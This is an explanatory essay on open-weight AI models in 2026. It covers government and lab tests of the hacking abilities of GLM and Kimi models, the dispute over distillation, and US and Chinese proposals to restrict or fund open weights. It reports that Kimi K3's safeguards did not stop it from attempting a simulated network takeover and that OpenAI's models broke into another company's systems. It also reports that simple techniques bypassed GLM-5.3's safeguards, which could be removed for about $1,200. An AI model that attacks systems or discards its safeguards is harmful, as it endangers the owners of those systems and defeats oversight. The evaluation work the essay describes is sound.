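GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 from February on the short tasks. On the network attack, it got about as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. That is a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6.

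AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, the model beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models. ExploitBench, the first test in the table, asks models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
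| ExploitBench score (%) | 24 | 32 | – |
| Flaws used to take full control (of 41) | – | 0 | 20 |
| Average steps in the network attack (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Network attacks completed (of 10) | – | 1 | 6–7 |

The simulated network had no active defenders, and triggering an alarm carried no penalty, so the results provide little evidence about attacks on well-protected companies. Still, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and its one success shows that an open-weight model could take over a small, badly defended network once it had a way in.

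Keeping American models closed delays attackers by only a few months, which weakens the case for strict secrecy. But the delay is useful if defenders already have the stronger closed models and use the time to fix flaws. AISI also warned that its estimate couldn't predict how soon open models would match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had made an unusually large jump in April.

### GLM-5.3 and the balance between attackers and defenders

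Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and initially gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It published the weights on August 25, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's argument that small security teams and developers of open-source software should have advanced defensive tools too. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with hacking skills as strong as GLM-5.3's, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, although his company had signed the letter three weeks earlier.

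Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on April 7 but restricted access to it because of its hacking ability. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's model had similar strengths. They and Amodei work for Anthropic, so the company had an interest in the result. Vonk (2026), who usually argues in favor of local models, gives the main figures in *Open weights, no brakes*. GLM-5.3 produced a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. On a second test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 percent and Mythos Preview on 6 percent, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 scored zero.

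The difference on ExploitBench is 1.5 percentage points, small enough to be due to chance. The open model had therefore roughly caught up with Mythos Preview on these tests within four and a half months, near the short end of AISI's range. Newer closed models were stronger. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. This was the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, but it was still behind the leading models.

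Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Saxe (2026) argues that defenders will probably have the advantage because they outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before releasing it. He adds that AI has for years been able to help trick people into giving up passwords, but has not transformed criminals' methods.

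Saxe also thinks attackers will avoid closed models because the developers monitor them. That supports Amodei's position as much as the letter's, because an open release can then give attackers an ability they would struggle to use elsewhere. Saxe answers that attackers already have powerful open models, so defenders should get the best tools available, open or closed.

Defenders can also get a head start without open weights. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. But such a program leaves out everyone the company doesn't select, which was Z.ai's complaint. Giving defenders a closed model first and the public an open one later would address both concerns, if people install the fixes in time. The programmer jyn, who sided with Anthropic's report despite noting the company's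 financial motive, thinks distributing the fixes is the hard part.

Later events are hard to interpret. Nathan Lambert, whose publication Interconnects AI signed the letter, argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been released with open weights in April. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, he saw little public evidence of harm. A wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, which some called "Black October", followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) wrote that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it.

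The number of disclosures can't settle the argument, because it doesn't show which models found the flaws or whether defenders found them before attackers did. Lambert's better point is that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could read files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox. A criminal would still have had to get people to visit the page, a problem CopyCop has also faced.

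### What inspection can fix

Open weights do help safety research. AISI uses them in some of its own work, and outside researchers must be able to train a model to measure how easily training removes its refusals. Their findings may improve safeguards in closed models too.

It helps much less with open copies already in use. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, but none of these techniques worked on the Claude models they tested with safeguards switched on. The difference comes partly from how much effort each developer made and partly from openness itself, since anyone with the weights can run the model without a separate filter. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards altogether at about $1,200.

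The letter's comparison with open-source software faces the objection Seger and colleagues raised in 2023 that people who want a dangerous ability will keep the old version of a model. A model's weights are also billions of numbers, so finding out what it can do usually takes experiments as well as reading the weights.

### The dispute over distillation

Amodei wants to stop large-scale distillation because it takes little computing power, which lets Chinese companies build better models than their limited supply of chips would otherwise allow. He thinks it can bring them within a few months of the leading American companies but not past them. The letter's signatories defend distillation as a widely used technique for improving and testing models, and distinguish it from "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models". They want targeted legal and commercial rules for those efforts,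 and Amodei says he agrees.

Amodei objects to distillation on an "industrial scale", and the signatories object to distillation that breaks the law, but neither gives a test for telling these apart from ordinary use. Distillation is also hard to prove. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and that Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. Critics also questioned Anthropic's standing to accuse others, because it had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

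How much a crackdown would achieve depends on whether distilled models are only imitations. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that models from unauthorized distillation seem comparable on selected benchmarks but don't match the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer always true and gave the hacking skills of GLM-5.1 as an example. Z.ai later had GLM-5.3 practice cyber tasks in controlled environments. By the company's figures, GLM-5.3 then beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed both at exploiting them. Such training can make a model better than the one it was distilled from, so cutting off access to the original model's answers would slow a company like Z.ai but not stop it.

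The dispute also affects people who use small models, because these are often trained on the outputs of larger ones, as Zephyr was. Strict rules against such training would hurt a small team like Zephyr's more than Meta, which can use its own larger models.

### What applies to small models in politics

Neither the signatories nor Amodei argues about elections or propaganda, and the models they had in mind don't fit on a gaming card. Sources differ on the size of GLM-5.3. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Z.ai built it on a base model with 700 billion parameters, while *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives 320 billion. At 4.5 bits per weight, the weights would take up 394 GB or 180 GB, respectively. Only some of the arguments apply to a model that fits in 24 GB.

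Of the arguments, the economic ones carry over best to small models, and they apply more fully to those models than to Kimi K3. A political scientist who runs Gemma 4 31B on a laptop doesn't need a hosting company, and a dispute between a developer and the White House can't interrupt their work.

The claim that defenders need comparable models is weaker in politics. A programmer can use a strong model to find and repair a software flaw, but no similar repair can stop voters from believing a false story. The best evidence against an influence operation also tends to come from its accounts, servers and payments, which investigators can study without a persuasive chatbot. Local models do help in smaller ways. Icard and colleagues, for example, used them to look for signs of Llama in CopyCop's articles.

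A propaganda article does nothing until somebody reads and believes it, whereas a working software exploit can damage every unpatched machine it reaches. Amodei's fear that attackers will gain more than defenders is therefore less worrying for political text than for biology, even though voters have no equivalent of a vaccine or a software update.

Amodei's point that nobody can recall released weights applies to models of every size, but the preparation time that AISI describes has already passed for political writing. Llama 3 could write passable election disinformation in 2024. His tests would not catch a small model that writes good propaganda, because they would exempt weaker models and don't cover persuasion. By his standard, such a model would probably count as a public good.

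He is right that a ban on American companies would not reach the people who cause the harm. CopyCop's operators, for example, are in Russia and already have their own server. A ban would affect American researchers and campaigns that use Qwen models lawfully.

The letter's argument about concentration also applies to politics, though the signatories don't develop this point. If a few companies supplied nearly all the models people used, their decisions about what the models refuse and how they lean politically would affect a large share of political writing. Open models differ in both respects, so someone who dislikes how one model behaves can retrain it or switch to another. But open weights don't give anyone an audience, and the companies that run social networks still decide much of what people see.

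Models small enough to run at home may soon become dangerous too. Small models have trailed the best closed ones by about a year in general ability. If they trail by the same amount in hacking, a model running on a gaming GPU could match Mythos Preview in the spring of 2027. This estimate is rough because small models may fall further behind on long attacks than on general tests. If it is right, a rule aimed at cyberattacks would also cover models that political scientists use to sort speeches.

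## Proposals to restrict or protect open weights in 2026

American proposals on open-weight models in 2026 ranged from banning Chinese models to funding American ones. Nearly all would apply to organizations that buy, export or release models, and none would do much about the copies people already have at home.

Suppose a volunteer for a congressional candidate in Ohio has downloaded Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba model from 2024, and uses it to write campaign messages. At 4.5 bits per weight, the file is about 4 GB. She can copy it to a USB stick in a few minutes and run it without an internet connection. The table shows how each proposal would apply to her copy.

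| Proposal | Who would have to comply | When it would act | Effect on the volunteer's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on Chinese models in government work | agencies and contractors | at purchase or use | none |
| Ban on Chinese models in business | US companies | at use | none, unless it also covered campaigns |
| Disclosure of Chinese models | US companies | at use | none, unless it also covered campaigns |
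| Export controls on weights | US developers | before the weights leave the country | none |
| Licensing or mandatory testing | developers of the most advanced models | before release | none |
| Antitrust safe harbor | AI companies that accept the deal | at each scheduled release | none, but she might switch to a newer American model |
| Public funding | developers who want the money | when they deliver a model | none, but she might switch to a newer American model |

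Only a broad ban could make her an offender. To enforce it, the authorities would have to find out what is on her computer, because they couldn't tell from a short text which model wrote it. She could also switch to a French or American model the same afternoon. The rules that do apply to her cover the messages themselves. Federal election law, for example, requires a campaign's advertisements to state who paid for them, whatever software wrote the text.

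### Bans on Chinese models

After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, as Amodei (2026) noted in *Our position on open-weights models*. By November the administration was considering a much milder measure that would require companies to disclose publicly that they use Chinese models, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. That would discourage use of the models without new restrictions that could anger business or Beijing.

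Lawmakers have focused on what the government itself buys. The No Adversarial AI Act would bar federal agencies from using AI made by companies with ties to the Chinese Communist Party or other foreign adversaries without special approval, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The China FIREWALL Act, which two representatives introduced on October 1, 2026, would also cover software built on such models. An American company that based its product on Qwen could lose its government customers, as Zhou (2026) explains in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

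The Senate's draft defense bill for 2027 names ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose models the Pentagon would have to stop using. It extends the ban to models substantially derived from theirs by fine-tuning, distillation, quantization or merging, which combines the weights of several models. Without this clause, a contractor could quantize a Qwen model, rename it and claim to be using something else.

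The clause would work only if investigators could recognize a derivative. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, identifies exact copies but changes completely if somebody alters a single weight. Comparing the weights works better, because a fine-tuned or quantized copy's weights stay close to the original's. A model distilled from Qwen may share no weights with it, so investigators would need the developer's training records.

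The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) met the same difficulty in a joint investigation with the House's select committee on China. The committees looked at how Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the Cursor programming tool used Chinese models, and compared the trend with the spread of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. They concluded that models would be harder to trace than equipment, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside other products. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that their 12 recommendations include a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Nobody can require such a list from the volunteer, though a government buyer can require one from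 a contractor.

The comparison with Huawei also exaggerates the danger of data being sent to the manufacturer. A phone network carries other people's data through the manufacturer's equipment, but downloaded weights can't send anything anywhere by themselves. The remaining risk is how the model behaves. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) cites tests in which Chinese models were easier to hijack than American ones, and several wrote less secure code for some users than for others. These problems matter more to a bank than to someone who uses a model to write leaflets and reads each one before printing it.

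A ban on publishing any open weights would go much further. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers et al. (2026) ask whether a government could implement one. American law could stop American companies from releasing models, but not Chinese companies such as Alibaba. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that ending American open releases would therefore steer the world toward Chinese models, which accounted for 41 percent of Hugging Face downloads in the past year. Developers have made more than 200,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone.

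### Export controls and tests before release

An export control requires a company to get a license before it sends a technology abroad. The order that took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models offline in the summer of 2026 required a license to give any foreign person access, even inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had to shut out everyone because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time. The order would not have worked on public weights.

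Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are one candidate, because a company needs thousands of them to train a large model. Controls on these chips would not restrict a volunteer whose model runs on an ordinary gaming card.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a license to export the weights of advanced closed models anywhere in the world, but it did not apply to published weights. The Trump administration rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take effect. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, conclude that the US government has no legal tool for controlling weights. Since the June order, that conclusion is too strong for closed models, but it still seems right for published ones.

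The exemption for published weights made sense, since licensing can't keep weights secret once anyone can download them. But it would also have rewarded companies for publishing by freeing their weights from the rule. To close that gap, a government would have to treat publication itself as an export. Just Security has also published a case against any export controls on open-source models, arguing that they would be porous and would disrupt innovation. It proposes instead choosing how to release each model according to its risks.

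Tests before release would come at a better time, while the developer still has the only copy. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters account of a bill that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September. The bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would allow the government to block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. The negotiators were still arguing over who would run the tests and had not published a text.

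The bill would cover only the most advanced models, and Cruz said he had biological or nuclear risks in mind. It would therefore not cover a new 7-billion-parameter model that wrote unusually persuasive campaign messages. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that any such program should explicitly include open-weight models, since a company ought to reduce a model's risks whether or not it plans to publish the weights. Özcan and colleagues would let the results of a risk assessment decide how openly a developer may release a model, so there would be more options than publishing it or keeping it closed.

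A House bill proposed in July, after OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. This could work for a model in a data center, but if a model is on thousands of home computers, the most the government could do is make American websites stop offering the file.

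### Whether publishing weights is speech

A requirement to get a license before publishing weights would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. American courts are especially suspicious of licensing speech because an official can block publication before a judge has heard the case. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech. The closest precedents concern computer code.

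In the 1990s, US export rules covered strong encryption software, and posting it online counted as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority held that programmers use source code, the form in which people write programs, to express ideas to one another. It struck down the export licensing system because officials had too much discretion and applicants had too little protection. The court then withdrew the decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the ruling never became a binding precedent.

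A year later, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that judges must consider what a program can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it.

Supporters of regulation have a better precedent in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). A hacker magazine had posted a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The appeals court accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order against publishing it, because the law targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed.

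A defender of open weights could argue that publishing them gives the public information that researchers study, alter and write about. Developers also decide during training what a model will say and refuse to say, much as an editor does. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected readers' rights by striking down a law that had the post office hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. The same reasoning might protect an American who wants to download a Chinese model.

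The government could answer that an automatic process produces the billions of numbers that make up the weights, and that people download them to make a machine work, not to read their author's ideas. In this respect, weights resemble a finished program more than source code. The judges in Bernstein's case stressed that they were not calling all software expressive.

Even if weights are speech, a court might uphold a law aimed at what they do. It would ask whether the law serves an important interest and restricts no more speech than it needs to. The government could probably defend a rule on models that help people make biological weapons. Restricting the volunteer's model would be much harder to defend, because any harm would come from what her messages say and whether voters believe them. A court would probably see such a restriction as regulating content, which the government can rarely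 justify, and political speech gets the strongest protection.

In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Court relied on the danger that China could collect data on the app's 170 million American users. Supporters of a ban on Chinese models might cite the ruling, but a model run locally sends its developer no data.

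Vagle advises building First Amendment protections into any licensing system, whether or not the courts end up requiring them. The Supreme Court set out the usual protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case. The censor must decide quickly, a court must be able to review the decision promptly, and the censor must go to court and prove its case. Under the reported terms of the Senate bill, a company could challenge a blocked release in federal court, but it would apparently have to start the lawsuit itself.

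### Paying for American open models

Other proposals would give American developers reasons to release more open-weight models. The leading AI companies want Congress to grant them a safe harbor from antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade. They could then cooperate against security threats, including distillation, without risking a lawsuit. The Manhattan Institute proposes that any company using the safe harbor be required to release capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, after each has passed an independent risk evaluation.

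The schedule matters because American open releases are now voluntary, so businesses can't plan around them. Meta currently releases the weights of the model before its best one, which is close to what the Manhattan Institute wants, but it can stop at any time. A company that fears distillation may well refuse the trade, since competitors with its weights would no longer need to collect answers through an API. The evaluations could also disrupt the schedule, because a developer whose model failed would have to fix it or keep it closed.

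Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, calls for public funding of open-weight models. His main proposal is an advance market commitment, in which the government promises a set sum to developers whose models meet published performance and safety criteria, and pays only on delivery. Donors have used a similar commitment to get vaccines made for poor countries. Hedlin thinks the program would need tens of billions of dollars. He also wants some federal agencies to favor American open-weight models, and developers of closed models to sell distillation rights so that smaller American companies could legally train on the best models' answers.

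Hedlin expects American companies to develop safeguards that are harder to remove and to spread those safeguards through their model releases. He also thinks the American and Chinese governments would find it easier to agree on safety standards if both had advanced open models to regulate. A safer American model would protect people who want the best or cheapest model, but it would not protect anyone from a person who deliberately chooses a dangerous one. It would also do little about political deception, which takes the same skills as honest writing.

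Small models need much less public money than Hedlin has in mind. By the earlier estimate, training K2 Horizon 7B on 36 trillion tokens would take 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations. An H100 chip performing 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about a million hours, costing about $2 million at $2 an hour. Salaries, data and failed experiments would add to that, but a government could fund a series of small open-source models for a tiny fraction of $10 billion.

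### China's position

Many of the small models that people run at home come from China, so the Chinese government's decisions could affect home users more than the US government's. In July 2026 China's leader, Xi Jinping, told a conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness", but in the same speech he demanded security and controllability. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, interprets this to mean that the government wants both but has not decided how to balance them.

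China has practical reasons to support open release. DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that the country had only 5 percent of America's computing power. Cheung and Wang argue that open weights partly make up for this, because developers around the world improve Chinese models and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to them. Government offices, banks and the military can also run the models offline on confidential data, without depending on a foreign company that could cut them off.

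Webster doubts that the Communist Party will turn against open models because dissidents can use them, though foreign observers often expect this. A dissident with a local model would still have to reach people through Chinese platforms, which verify users' identities and monitor what they post. He thinks a cyberattack on Chinese interests is a more plausible trigger. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little, because most people lack the hardware to run them at a threatening scale. This doesn't apply to small models, which anyone can run but which are also less capable.

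Chinese legal scholars have proposed controls that depend on a model's importance. At a Supreme People's Court meeting in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested that developers should only have to register basic open-source technology with a regulator. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and technology central to national security would generally stay closed. A new 7-billion-parameter model would presumably only need to be registered.

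In July, China's Commerce Ministry discussed limits on foreign access to the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The strictest option was to bar public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. On October 16, the ministry published draft export controls covering 23 AI technologies. CNAS wrote in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* that the draft could mark a shift away from Beijing's long support for open models.

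The draft's details are less drastic. It would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would not cover API access or technology that is already public, and it promises simpler licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). China Money Network's *China’s Proposal to Restrict Export of AI, Chip, and Solar Technologies* (2026) reports that models with 2 trillion or more parameters, or with certain leading capabilities, could face restrictions. The size threshold would cover Kimi K3 but is 57 times the parameter count of Qwen4 35B A3B.

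If Beijing closed only the largest Chinese models, companies could still release small ones. Alibaba could keep a large model private, distill it and publish the result, just as Meta trained Muse Glimmer on the closed Muse Spark. But outside developers could no longer make their own small models from the large model's weights.

A complete stop would hurt less at first than the download figures suggest. Home users could switch to the American Inkling 2 Mini or, on an 8 GB card, to K2 Horizon 7B. The loss would grow over time because the remaining developers would face less competitive pressure to release better models or to use licenses as permissive as Alibaba's.

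Companies might also close their models without being ordered to. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models private, and Alibaba's engineers and managers reportedly disagreed in January over whether to publish weights or earn more from the API. None of this would affect the volunteer's copy of Qwen2.5-7B, because Alibaba can't withdraw the Apache license from people who already have the model and follow the license's terms.

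### What governments had adopted by December 2026

Most of the American proposals had not been adopted. According to Zhou, in mid-October the US had no general ban on Chinese open-weight models and no comprehensive executive-branch policy on distillation, and neither the China FIREWALL Act nor the restrictions in the defense bill had become law. A bill to promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones had advanced in Congress in September, as The Star reported in *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In late November the disclosure rule was still under consideration, and the chairmen of the two House committees were asking President Trump to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing resources.

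The U.S. government has some measures in force. The Energy Department runs the Genesis Open Models Initiative, which promotes open-weight models. Z.ai is on the Commerce Department's Entity List. The listing restricts what Americans may export to the company but does not stop them from downloading its models.

Companies have also acted on their own. Anthropic said in October that new safeguards had cut by 90 to 99 percent the amount of its models' reasoning that outsiders could extract, and had led it to ban tens of thousands of accounts. Zhou reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser who had criticized Anthropic in the summer, suggested that such defenses could reduce the need for immediate government intervention.

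China has required exporters to register certain technology transfers since October 16. The public could comment on the draft controls until November 15, before the ministry settled the final rules. The European Union's AI Act already sets binding rules for the largest open models.

The newest American restriction applies to computing power. CNAS reports that on November 16 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to address Chinese companies' practice of using advanced chips over the internet instead of importing them. If the rule works, it could slow the training of new Chinese models, including the large models that companies distill into small ones.
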